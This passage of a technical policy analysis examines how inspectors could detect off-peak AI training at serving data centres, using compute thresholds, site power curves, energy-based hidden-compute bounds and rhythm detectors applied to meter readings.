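An inspector with many sites to cover can instead solve the formula for the smallest fleet that could reach a threshold. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours. The next table assumes that the operator lends 40 percent of its chips for nine useful hours a night, like the example site. It uses a year as the longest plausible run because Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats the compute of a one-year run as a soft upper limit.

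| Threshold | Chip-hours needed | Smallest fleet that passes it in four weeks | Smallest fleet that passes it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 6,900 | 70 chips | 5 chips |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 690 | 53 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 6,900 | 530 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 69,000 | 5,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 690,000 | 53,000 |

If the rule concerns only runs above 10^26 FLOP, the inspector can ignore off-peak training in any fleet well below 50,000 H100-class chips. The example site would need 386 nights to reach that threshold, slightly more than a year. For the European threshold, the cut-off is about 5,000 chips. DeepSeek's serving fleet of early 2025 was smaller than that, but it could have passed the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under three months.

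The treaty's lower limits would cover nearly every commercial service. The example site takes 21 minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty starts to require approval, and three and a half hours to reach 10^23, the treaty's limit for further training of older models. The European Commission also uses 10^23 to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that figure in July.

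These cut-offs fall as chips improve. With Rubin chips at 16-bit precision, a fleet needs only a quarter as many chips. NVIDIA describes a planned Japanese site with 27,500 Rubin chips. If that site served users and used its chips for off-peak training on the same terms, the training would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 175 nights.

The cut-offs also apply only to training at one site in its spare hours. An operator can do more training by combining several fleets or by taking chips away from users during the day. The inspector therefore has to add up the fleets under one owner before ruling any of them out.

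### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The later stages of training can take far fewer chip-hours than pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 119,000 chip-hours for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. The example site could do the long-text training in six hours and the other two stages in a total of 15 minutes. On the chips that DeepSeek's own serving released, the long-text training would have taken 12 days and the other two stages half a day.

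The figure of 5,000 chip-hours is low for a current model. It dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. It also excludes the training of DeepSeek's R1 series, from which DeepSeek copied some of the model's reasoning ability. Even a hundred times as much, 500,000 chip-hours, would fit into three nights at the example site.

Small additions of training compute can still matter legally, because the European threshold is cumulative. If a model has already been trained with 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, one more night of training at the example site takes it past 10^25. An inspector needs the model's training history as well as that night's compute to tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

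The European guidelines apply a different test to a company that modifies someone else's model. The modification counts once it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or a little over four nights of off-peak training.

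For reinforcement learning, the estimate should assume a lower fraction of peak, because much of the work is generating tokens in rollouts. Scher and Thiergart explain that memory speed limits a chip more when it generates tokens than when it reads a prompt. According to figures that Atlas Cloud reproduces, each of DeepSeek's serving nodes generated about 14,800 tokens per second. At two operations per active parameter, that is 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or 14 percent of the 16-bit peak, not counting the extra operations that long texts require. At the same rate, a night of rollouts at the example site comes to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of what the site could do in pretraining.

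Rollouts probably count toward the European total. The European Commission includes compute spent generating private training data, even for samples the developer later discards, but excludes evaluations that don't improve the model. If two overnight jobs ran the same model on the same tasks, one to generate training data and the other only to evaluate the model, only the first would add to the total.

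## Reading the site's daily power curve and energy total

At the example site, off-peak training could pass 10^25 FLOP in 39 nights. To find out whether it did, an inspector can start with a site meter, which is their own power meter on the whole site's supply. It gives a daily curve of the site's power draw and an energy total for any period. The inspector can compare the curve with the one expected from serving alone, and use the total to calculate the most operations the chips could have performed.

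### Why power falls less than demand

Requests can fall sharply at night while power falls only a little. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of traffic on a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs that serves AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level, but GPU power stayed at 80.0 percent and utilisation fell only from 74.8 to 61.4 percent. The 80 percent may be relative to the two-week peak, since the study plots power that way. If so, power fell even less from its daytime level.

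Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference or mention whether batch jobs used the spare capacity at night, but their figures narrow down the causes. Utilisation at night was 82 percent of the daytime figure, almost the same ratio as for power. Power therefore followed how busy the chips were, but it is unclear why they stayed so busy with about a sixth of the requests.

One possible cause is work that the request counts leave out, such as batch jobs or training, which would keep the power up. The counts come from a sample of the traffic, while the power and utilisation figures cover the whole cluster. The counts are also a poor measure of how many GPUs each model uses. Two models each received about 9 percent of the requests, but one typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs as the other.

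Smaller batches probably contribute too. The platform runs more than 1,000 copies of its models. A copy answering five requests can keep its chips busy almost as long as one answering fifty, because the chips must read the model's weights from memory at every step either way. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) analyses H100 measurements in which average power rises with batch size, so chips with small batches should draw somewhat less power for the same busy time.

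Automated tasks are a weaker explanation. Software starts 36 percent of the platform's tasks, and these arrive more evenly over the day than tasks started by users. But their requests already count toward the 17.6 percent, and their median prompt is 27,400 tokens, compared with 52,000 for users' requests. A larger share of automated requests at night should therefore reduce the computing needed per request.

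### What idle chips draw

A chip waiting for requests still draws power, and it draws more when a program is loaded. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, logged 14 H100s in production for 18 days. Idle chips averaged 74.7 watts without a program loaded and 145.5 watts with one. In a controlled test on an H100, power jumped from 71.8 to 121.7 watts as soon as a program opened a connection to the chip, because the chip raised its clock speed from 345 to 1,980 megahertz and kept it there. Filling up to 64 gigabytes of memory changed the power by less than a watt. A loaded but idle H100 therefore draws 17 to 21 percent of its 700-watt maximum.

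Leaving a loaded chip inactive for longer doesn't bring its power down. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) left one inactive for up to 2,048 seconds (about 34 minutes), and its clock speed and power were still high at the end. They also recorded 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days and found that serving jobs used 48 percent of their energy during inactive periods. When they replayed commercial traffic on their own chips, this share ranged from 7 percent for one chat service to 65 percent for coding requests, which were short and left more gaps.

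Zheng and colleagues recorded night-time power at 80 percent of the daytime level, which idle power alone can't explain. Suppose a chip draws 122 watts when loaded but idle, and 500 watts when busy. If its busy time had fallen in line with requests, from 74.8 to 13 percent, its average power would have fallen to 42 percent of the daytime level. At the night-time utilisation they measured, it would have fallen only to 87 percent. The recorded figure is slightly lower than that, which fits smaller batches. Something kept the chips busy at night, but the published figures can't show whether it was small batches of user requests, batch jobs or training.

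Utilisation also isn't enough to predict how much power a site should draw. Lei and colleagues took a serving load that had been spread over eight GPUs, concentrated it on a few of them and slowed down the rest. Average utilisation hardly changed and energy use fell to 56 percent of its original level, but 95th-percentile response times rose by 80 to 93 percent. Two honest sites with the same demand and utilisation can therefore differ by almost a factor of two in GPU energy.

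### The curve of a whole serving site

Few companies publish the power curve of a serving site, so researchers build one from measurements of single servers. In *From Servers to Sites*, Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026) measured how a GPU server's power changes with the number of requests it is handling. They then simulated a site with 240 servers of eight A100s each, using one day of coding requests from Microsoft's cloud service.

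The simulated site's power peaked at 0.75 megawatts in the afternoon and averaged 0.63, compared with 1.19 if every server had drawn its rated power. It rose and fell with demand, though not in proportion, and sometimes lagged because requests wait in a queue before they reach a GPU. The standard deviation was 58 percent of the mean for one server but 13 percent for the site, because the servers' bursts rarely coincided. Wilkins and colleagues produced this smoothing by shifting each server's traffic by a random amount of time, and they note that more closely linked traffic would reduce it.

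Even with no requests, such a site would draw about 0.51 megawatts, or two thirds of its peak. Wilkins and colleagues assume a constant 1 kilowatt per server for everything except the GPUs, and add 30 percent for cooling and other building loads, which comes to 0.31 megawatts. An idle A100 with a program loaded draws about 80 watts in Vadari's measurements, so the GPUs would add another 0.20 megawatts.

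The expected curve also changes over the year. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6.12 billion requests that one serving company handled between April 2025 and April 2026. The daily and weekly cycles persisted all year, but daily requests rose until late summer and autumn and then declined. Prompts also became longer and answers shorter, which affects power because, according to Wilkins and colleagues, a GPU draws 80 to 90 percent of its maximum while it processes prompts and 40 to 60 percent while it generates answers. An inspector who compares tonight's load with a baseline from six months ago could mistake a change in traffic for training.

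### What backfilling adds at the example site

Suppose all 50,000 chips at the example site serve users by day and 20,000 of them are spare at night. A serving chip might average 400 watts, near the top of the range for generating answers, because it spends some time reading prompts. A training chip might average 630 watts, or 90 percent of the maximum, because its power dips each time it exchanges results.

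The rest of the server also draws power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s during training. The chips can account for at most 5.6 kilowatts of that, which leaves about 350 watts per chip for everything else. The table uses this figure as a constant and adds Epoch AI's 8 percent for cooling and other building loads. On these assumptions, the site draws 40.5 megawatts by day.

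| What the 20,000 spare chips do at night | Their load | Whole site | Compared with daytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, no program loaded | 9.1 MW | 33.4 MW | 82% |
| Idle, models loaded | 10.2 MW | 34.5 MW | 85% |
| Batch inference at the same power as serving | 16.2 MW | 40.5 MW | 100% |
| Training | 21.2 MW | 45.5 MW | 112% |

Training draws 21.2 megawatts, but the metered load rises by only 11.0 because the same chips and servers were already drawing 10.2 while idle. An inspector who divided the rise by the full power of a training chip would count about 10,400 chips instead of 20,000. The correct divisor is the difference in power between a training chip and an idle one, about 550 watts at the meter. The rise is larger than 11.0 megawatts if the rest of the server also draws less when idle, and it is the full 21.2 if the operator would otherwise have switched the servers off.

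The idle level depends on how the operator runs the site. Vadari calculates that reloading a large model takes as much energy as keeping an H100 ready for about four and a half minutes, so an operator who wanted to save energy would unload the model from spare chips overnight. At the example site, this lowers the load by 1.1 megawatts, as much as 2,000 chips add when they switch from idling to training.

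### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

At the example site, the night load equals the daytime load if all the spare chips run batch inference. The two are also equal if about 10,900 of those chips train and the other 9,100 stay idle. The inspector would see the same flat power curve in both cases.

A flat line can also have other causes. The users may live in several time zones, or automated tasks may run through the night. Batteries and power-smoothing equipment can alter the curve, and the constant load of servers and cooling flattens any curve at the meter. If the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied had the same power figures per chip as the example site, its 20 percent drop in GPU power would reduce total site power by only 11 percent.

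A night load above the daytime level, as in the last row of the table, is more informative because it suggests that the chips are doing heavier work than ordinary serving. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud servers in which training peaks came within about 3 percent of the available power, while inference left about 21 percent unused. But a batch inference job that mostly reads long documents could run its chips at 85 percent of maximum power. On 20,000 chips, it would draw only 0.8 megawatts less than training, which is less than 2 percent of the site's load.

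A deep trough doesn't rule out training either. Suppose the inspector can predict the night load without training to within 5 percent, or 1.7 megawatts. About 3,100 chips could train within that margin. They would perform 4 × 10^22 FLOP in a nine-hour night and reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 25 nights.

The curve is more useful for checking what the operator has declared. If the register lists 20,000 chips as idle from midnight to nine and the site draws 45 megawatts instead of the 34 expected with those chips idle, the entry is almost certainly wrong. If the register lists batch inference on all of them, the inspector has to know how much power that job should draw to check the entry.

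### From an energy total to a limit on hidden work

The inspector would also like to know how much computing the chips can have done beyond the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit for a single machine in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* This hidden-compute bound, β, is the most undeclared computation that an energy reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity. They start from a simple relation:

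energy = cost per operation × operations + overhead

Overhead is everything the machine draws apart from the operations themselves, including its idle power. If the machine performs both declared and hidden work in the measured period, the relation becomes

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E_0,

where C_dec and C_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_dec and r_hid are their average energy costs, and E_0 is the overhead.

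An inspector who knew the overhead and both values of energy per operation could solve this for C_hid. But the energy per operation depends on details that a power meter doesn't measure. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the number format changed it by a factor of 13.5 and the data values by a factor of 1.9. The supply voltage also changes it, by an estimated factor of 1.5. The inspector therefore has only a range for each quantity.

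The ranges lead to an energy cap. The most energy that the declared work could honestly take is r_high × C_dec plus the highest possible overhead, so a reading up to that level raises no alarm. If the declared work and the overhead actually took as little as possible, hidden work could account for the whole difference:

C_hid ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE_0] / r_hid

Here ΔE_0 is the width of the overhead range, and r_hid takes its lowest plausible value. Let C_max be the number of operations the machine could perform in the period at peak speed, and let h be the declared work as a share of it. Dividing by C_max gives

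energy cap = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hid + ΔE_0 / (r_hid × C_max).

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which sets a capacity cap:

capacity cap = (1 − h) × γ

γ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by the peak speed of the declared work's format. On an A100 with declared work in 16-bit numbers, γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers and 1 if it also uses 16-bit numbers. β is the smaller of the two caps. As h rises, the energy cap loosens because there is more declared work whose energy use is uncertain, while the capacity cap tightens because less free time remains. So β is highest where the two caps are equal.

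The derivation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran in the declared number format. The inspector has to confirm the work and its format by other means. The bound is also conservative, because it uses the value of every quantity that most favours a cheating operator, and perhaps no real run can reach all of these values at once.

### The A100 experiments

To put numbers into the formula, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, on one A100. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. With 16-bit numbers, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Idle power ranged from 62.9 watts with nothing loaded to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5 percent meter error, they took the overhead range to be 41.2 watts wide.

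They measured the energy used by hidden work by adding increasing amounts of it to a fixed amount of declared work in ten-second periods. Each extra operation used at least 0.51 picojoules with 8-bit numbers and 0.76 with 16-bit numbers. These figures are lower than total energy divided by total operations because they exclude the idle power the chip would have drawn anyway. For the same reason, the rise at the example site's meter is smaller than the training load.

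With these values, the formula gives the following bounds for declared work in 16-bit numbers.

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy cap, 8-bit hidden work | Capacity cap, 8-bit hidden work | β, 8-bit hidden work | β, 16-bit hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
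| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, at h = 0.42, the energy reading cannot rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The value can exceed 1 because capacity is counted at 16-bit speed, and 8-bit operations are up to twice as fast. If the inspector knows that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66, at h = 0.34. These results use the manufacturer's peak speeds. At the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, 1.16 would become 0.91.

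They also tested how much of this room real hidden work can fill, by comparing pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same total energy, but one also did undeclared work. The most undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at h = 0.216, where the formula gives 0.72. The true worst case for an inspector with only a meter and a check on the number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

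### Checks that lower the bound

An inspector with more information can narrow the ranges. Kimpson and colleagues add three restrictions, each on top of the previous ones.

The inspector could run the declared work again on trusted hardware and measure the energy it uses. This nearly removes the range of possible energy use for declared work and lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, assuming the inspector's chips and the operator's differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3 percent, but nobody has measured the gap between different kinds of hardware. If it were 0.2 picojoules, the worst case would be about 0.54. The inspector would also have to know the operator's clock speed, since the voltage depends on it, and no method for determining it is ready to use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the worst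 case at about 1.

The next restriction is that the hidden work be useful. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which is useless. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured a layer of a real language model on real text, and each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. If hidden work uses that much energy per operation, the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations, and the worst case falls to 0.071. They tested only two versions of this layer, both mostly in 8-bit numbers, and don't claim that all useful work uses as much energy.

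Finally, a chip that works through the whole period can't have the low idle power of a chip with nothing loaded. Excluding the unloaded state narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the worst case to 0.059. Most of what remains comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor measuring the overhead directly at the site would lower the bound to 0.030.

The 0.059 figure therefore depends on all of these conditions. For an inspector who has only a power meter and a way to check the number format, the figure is still 1.16.

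### Applying the bound to the off-peak hours

For training at night, the threshold for β is about 0.40, the share of its capacity that a chip uses if it trains without interruption at 40 percent of peak speed, as at the example site. If β is higher, the energy total leaves room for as many operations as a full night of training. Values of 1.16 and 0.66 are therefore too high to be useful, and 0.34 is only just below the threshold. At 0.059, the inspector could rule out all but about a seventh of a night's training on that chip.

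The bound is loosest when h, the declared operations as a fraction of what the chips could do at peak speed, is between 0.34 and 0.42. A lightly used fleet may fall in that range during the trough, but so does a chip that spends the whole night on declared training at 40 percent of peak. At a capped site, the bound may therefore be close to its loosest at night even when every chip is busy.

Ordinary serving has a lower h. DeepSeek's serving nodes generated answers at about 14 percent of peak speed. In the table's row for 0.14, β is 0.56 for 8-bit hidden work and 0.37 for 16-bit, so a serving-only site is not much easier to check by energy alone.

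These figures may be too pessimistic about training, which uses more energy per operation than the cheapest operations do. An A100 that trained at 40 percent of peak and drew its full 400 watts would use about 2.6 picojoules per operation above its idle power, close to the 2.53 that Kimpson and colleagues measured for the language-model layer. They don't report a result for an inspector who assumes only this energy use and doesn't re-run the declared work, but their formula gives 0.11 at h = 0.14, a little over a quarter of a night's training.

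For serving, though, even the declared range is uncertain. The A100 experiments used large matrix multiplications, which do a lot of arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. A chip generating answers uses a much larger share of its energy to fetch numbers. Kimpson and colleagues expect memory use to affect energy use far more in that case than the 4 percent they measured. The range for serving could then be wider than 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and β could be higher.

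All the measured values also come from one GPU model, and the researchers couldn't control its clock speed. They read the energy from a counter on the chip. An inspector's meter would also count the energy used for power conversion and cooling, and this difference widens the overhead range.

Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a whole site. Each chip has its own declared share and its own free time, and the operator decides how to divide the work among the chips. An inspector therefore can't get a limit for the example site by multiplying β for one A100 by 50,000 chips. The formula also uses only total energy, so it leaves out the second-to-second changes in power, where training and serving differ most.

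## Searching the mixed load for the rhythm of a training run

Training can make a site's power rise and fall about once a second, even when its total energy use looks ordinary. Kimpson and colleagues' *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a detector that searches a meter's readings for this rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings. However, all the readings were simulated, and the main tests didn't combine a training run with a large serving load, the mix an inspector would see at a site that trains during off-peak hours.

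### From power readings to a score

The rhythm's frequency drifts, so a test for one exact frequency would miss the training run. The detector instead tracks the frequency as it changes, using the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path through a series of noisy measurements. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and physicists later used it to search for gravitational waves.

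The detector cuts 300 seconds of readings into 36 frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half. For each one, the detector calculates a spectrum, which gives the strength of the load's fluctuations at each frequency. The search covers 0.3 to 1.7 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in 23 steps of 1/16 Hz. The detector then compares each frequency with the rest of its frame:

contrast = ln(strength at this frequency / median strength in this frame)

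A contrast of 0 means typical strength, and a contrast of 1 means 2.7 times that. Dividing by the median keeps a general change in the load from counting as a rhythm.

Next, the detector picks one frequency in every frame so that the whole path gets the highest possible score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − steps moved between frames) / number of frames

A strong rhythm that drifts in frequency still scores well, because the contrast along its path outweighs the penalty for changing frequency. The random peaks of a serving load appear at a different frequency in each frame, so the penalty cancels much of the contrast that a path gains by jumping between them.

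Even pure noise has a best path, so a trace's score has to be compared with scores from a site without the training run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated traces from such a site and set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of them exceeded. In their example the threshold was about 0.91, and a serving load scored 0.73. To reach 0.91, a steady rhythm has to be about 2.5 times as strong as the typical frequency in its frame, averaged over the frames.

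The detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute window. A nine-hour night has 108 windows, so a site that isn't hiding a training run would set off the detector about once a night.

At a real site, the inspector would need a threshold based on that site's own load. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting it from recordings known to contain no training, or from artificial traces derived from the recording under test. Scher and Thiergart had pointed out that temporary access to the operator's code would give an inspector correctly labelled examples. If a site trains every night, the obvious training-free recordings come from the daytime and would lack the batch jobs that run only at night, some of which may have their own rhythm.

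### Detection rates and the meter

In the main test, one training run made up 90 percent of the computing load. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the remaining 10 percent. The comparison traces had the same small jobs, but serving replaced the main run. Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 traces of each kind for each condition.

| Typical drift of the rhythm | Runs found by the path-following detector | Runs found by a fixed-frequency test |
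|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | – |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

An idealised test given the average spectra of both kinds of load detected every run at every level of drift. The path-following detector, which isn't given these spectra, therefore missed very little in these simulations. The threshold is less certain than it appears in the table, because it rests on the two highest-scoring of 200 traces without training.

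The detector needs a reasonably fast meter, but not a specialized one. It worked with two or more readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32 percent even when the meter reported 20 times a second, because each reading covered a whole cycle of a one-second rhythm and the high and low phases cancelled out.

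Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter had no filter against fast fluctuations. Without one, rhythms faster than 1 Hz appear at a lower frequency, where the detector can still find them. A meter with such a filter needs at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

Many transmission utilities already monitor the grid with suitable instruments, called phasor measurement units. These typically report 30 to 120 times a second and measure fluctuations between 0.1 and 2 Hz well, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), which compared the options for the US Department of Energy. The utilities' ordinary control systems update only every one to five seconds, which is too slow.

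The training rhythm must also still be visible in the power load at the meter. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, cites a limit of roughly 50 milliseconds on how fast a facility's load can change, so server power supplies shouldn't blur a one-second cycle, but other equipment might. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power system that suppressed at least 90 percent of the fluctuations around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent. They didn't test batteries or power-smoothing equipment that flatten the load completely, and their method doesn't cover runs that abandon synchronised steps.

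### Whether the tests cover backfilling

The main test compares a site that mostly trains with one that mostly serves, but a site that backfills does both at once. Even if serving is the smaller part of the load, its fluctuations appear in the same readings as the training rhythm.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested a main training run mixed with other work, but the traces contained no serving. They lowered the main run's share of the load in stages from 90 to 20 percent, and the detector still found every run. Their appendix explains that small training runs and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest of the load. With the main run at 20 percent, each of those eight jobs had a tenth of the load and a noticeable rhythm of its own.

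In another test, a training run made up half the load and "unrelated co-resident work" the other half. Three classifiers, each using several features of the trace, detected the training run every time. This test is closer to backfilling, but the paper doesn't specify what the other work was or how much it fluctuated. An inspector therefore has no published detection rate for a training run alongside a large serving load.

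### An illustration with a large serving load

The missing case can be estimated from how fluctuations add up. The following illustration uses the study's parameters but is not one of its results.

Suppose a site has N chips, and one synchronised training run uses a share s of them. The training chips rise and fall together, so their combined swing is proportional to sN. The strength of a fluctuation is the square of its size, so the strength of the rhythm is proportional to s²N². The other (1 − s)N chips run separate copies of a model. If those copies fluctuate independently, it is their squared fluctuations that add up, and the strength of the serving noise is proportional to (1 − s)N. Dividing one by the other gives

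signal-to-noise ratio ∝ s²N / (1 − s).

For the example site, with 50,000 chips, the right-hand side is 8,333 when one third of the chips are training, 132 when 5 percent are, and 5 when 1 percent are. Shrinking the run from a third of the site to 1 percent makes it about 1,650 times as hard to see.

The study's parameters give a rough value for the missing constant. A simulated serving load fluctuates by 40 percent of its peak power, spread evenly between 0.1 and 4 Hz. That range covers 62 of the detector's frequency steps, so each step contains 0.4² / 62, or about 0.003 after allowing for a slower variation that the simulation adds. A training group of the same size drops by 30 percent of its peak in each cycle. The main component of that swing has an amplitude of about 0.16 and a strength of 0.16² / 2, or 0.013. Irregular timing spreads it over neighbouring steps and leaves about half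 in the strongest one. A training group is therefore roughly twice as strong as one serving copy of equal size. If each serving copy uses eight chips, the ratio becomes

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ s²N / 4(1 − s).

A steady rhythm reaches the score of 0.91 at a ratio of about 2. The table gives the ratio for the example site when the serving copies fluctuate independently, partly together, or entirely together.

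| Share of chips in the run | Chips | Independent copies | Correlation of 1% between copies | All copies in step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20,000 | 3,300 | 87 | 0.9 |
| One third | 16,700 | 2,100 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 500 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

With independent copies, a large serving load hides very little. A run on a third of the site is obvious, a run on 5 percent is still clear, and a run on 1 percent is borderline. The smallest visible run would need about √(8N) chips, or 630 at the example site. In a fleet ten times larger it would need 2,000, which is a smaller share of the fleet.

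In the last column, by contrast, the simulated serving load would probably hide a training run alongside it on 40 percent of the chips. Kimpson and colleagues modelled this load as a single unit instead of many independent copies.

The copies at a real site should be much closer to independent, but even a small correlation matters when there are thousands of copies. If 1 percent of each copy's fluctuation is common to all, that part adds up in step, just as training does, and the search no longer finds the run on 5 percent of the chips. The correlation would have to be in the second-to-second fluctuations, because a rise in demand over the morning is far too slow to affect the search.

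No published measurement settles how strongly the copies are correlated at this speed. The smooth site curve that Wilkins and colleagues simulated can't serve as a check, because they staggered the servers' requests themselves. In *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues expect inference to run on smaller synchronised groups than training and therefore cause smaller swings, but they don't measure this either.

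Several other assumptions affect the table:

- A serving copy may use many more than eight chips. With 80 chips per copy there are a tenth as many independent parts, and every ratio in the column for independent copies falls by a factor of ten. The run on 5 percent of the chips would then be barely visible.
- The largest ratios are too high. A run's irregular timing affects all its chips at once, so this part of the noise grows with the run and limits the contrast.
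- The meter's own noise matters more at a large site. In the simulations, serving fluctuations were about 10,000 times as strong as the meter noise, which was 0.5 percent of a typical reading. Averaging over 6,250 copies would use up nearly all of that margin, so finding small runs would take a more precise meter.
- Training may swing more deeply than the model assumes. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters can lose 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second. A drop three times as deep would make the rhythm nine times as strong and lift the run on 1 percent of the chips from 1.3 to about 11.

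### What recordings from real sites add

The simulations use the training model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They based it on published descriptions of data-centre power because measurements from the newest facilities weren't public. According to Kimpson and colleagues, its output looked right to data-centre engineers and resembled public traces, but Ko and Zhu had no facility data for a numerical comparison. The serving model has not been compared with any recordings. The whole field has this weakness. Cheerla found that almost all simulation studies of such oscillations use load profiles that are artificial or derived from computer logs.

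The utility Dominion Energy has published one of the few long recordings. In July 2025, its engineers noticed swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a power line in Virginia after another line went out of service, and at first they suspected a fault in the grid. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced the swings to a data centre rated at 100 megawatts, whose load had been cycling at 0.4 Hz since before the outage.

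The recording shows that a strong, regular cycle can reach a meter on the grid. The size of the swing also helps narrow down its cause. If the site had 100,000 chips that drew 1 kilowatt each, and every chip switched fully on and off at random, the combined load would fluctuate by about √100,000 kilowatts, or 0.3 megawatts. A swing of 10 megawatts or more needs many chips acting together or a large piece of shared equipment. Mishra and colleagues don't identify the workload, so an inspector with the same data would know that the site's load had a rhythm but not that training caused it.

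The cycle also changed over the year. It ran at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, but the most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, and each pattern lasted at least several days. The detector's search starts at 0.3 Hz, so it doesn't cover a 0.2 Hz cycle directly.

Ordinary training can be that slow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts a training step at one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, and Krajacic and colleagues cite swings from 0.05 to 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues assumed 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. A run at 0.2 Hz completes only about three cycles in 16 seconds, so an inspector can use longer frames to search lower frequencies.

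Even without that change, the detector might notice a slow run indirectly. A load that switches between two levels also fluctuates at multiples of its main frequency. In the formula that Krajacic and colleagues use, the size of the component at h times the main frequency is

A_h = (4P / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|,

where P is half the full swing and D is the fraction of each cycle spent at high power. If D is 0.675, the middle of the range that Kimpson and colleagues assume, the component at twice the main frequency has about 27 percent of the strength of the main one. A run at 0.2 Hz would therefore leave a weaker trace at 0.4 Hz, inside the search range. Mishra and colleagues saw such multiples in the Virginia data, but nobody has measured how often the detector would catch a run this way.

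### Honest loads with a rhythm

The detector responds to a repeating schedule, whatever produces it. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with simulations of five loads that train no model:

- a program unrelated to AI with a cycle like that of training
- a power controller that oscillates at 0.4 Hz
- a serving load whose requests arrive in regular waves at 0.9 Hz
- a job that calculates how a model's weights should change but never changes them
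- a job that carries out complete training steps and discards each result.

Three classifiers, which had separated ordinary serving from training perfectly, labelled each of these loads as training in at least 97 percent of traces. A faster meter wouldn't solve the problem, because no analysis of power patterns can distinguish two jobs that produce the same one.

Batch inference is the most relevant case for a site that backfills. Kimpson and colleagues expect that some batch jobs, such as bulk evaluations of a model, repeat synchronised steps and could look like training. They expect the same of constantly busy groups of servers that only process prompts. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate either case, and the nearest one they tested was the regular waves of requests.

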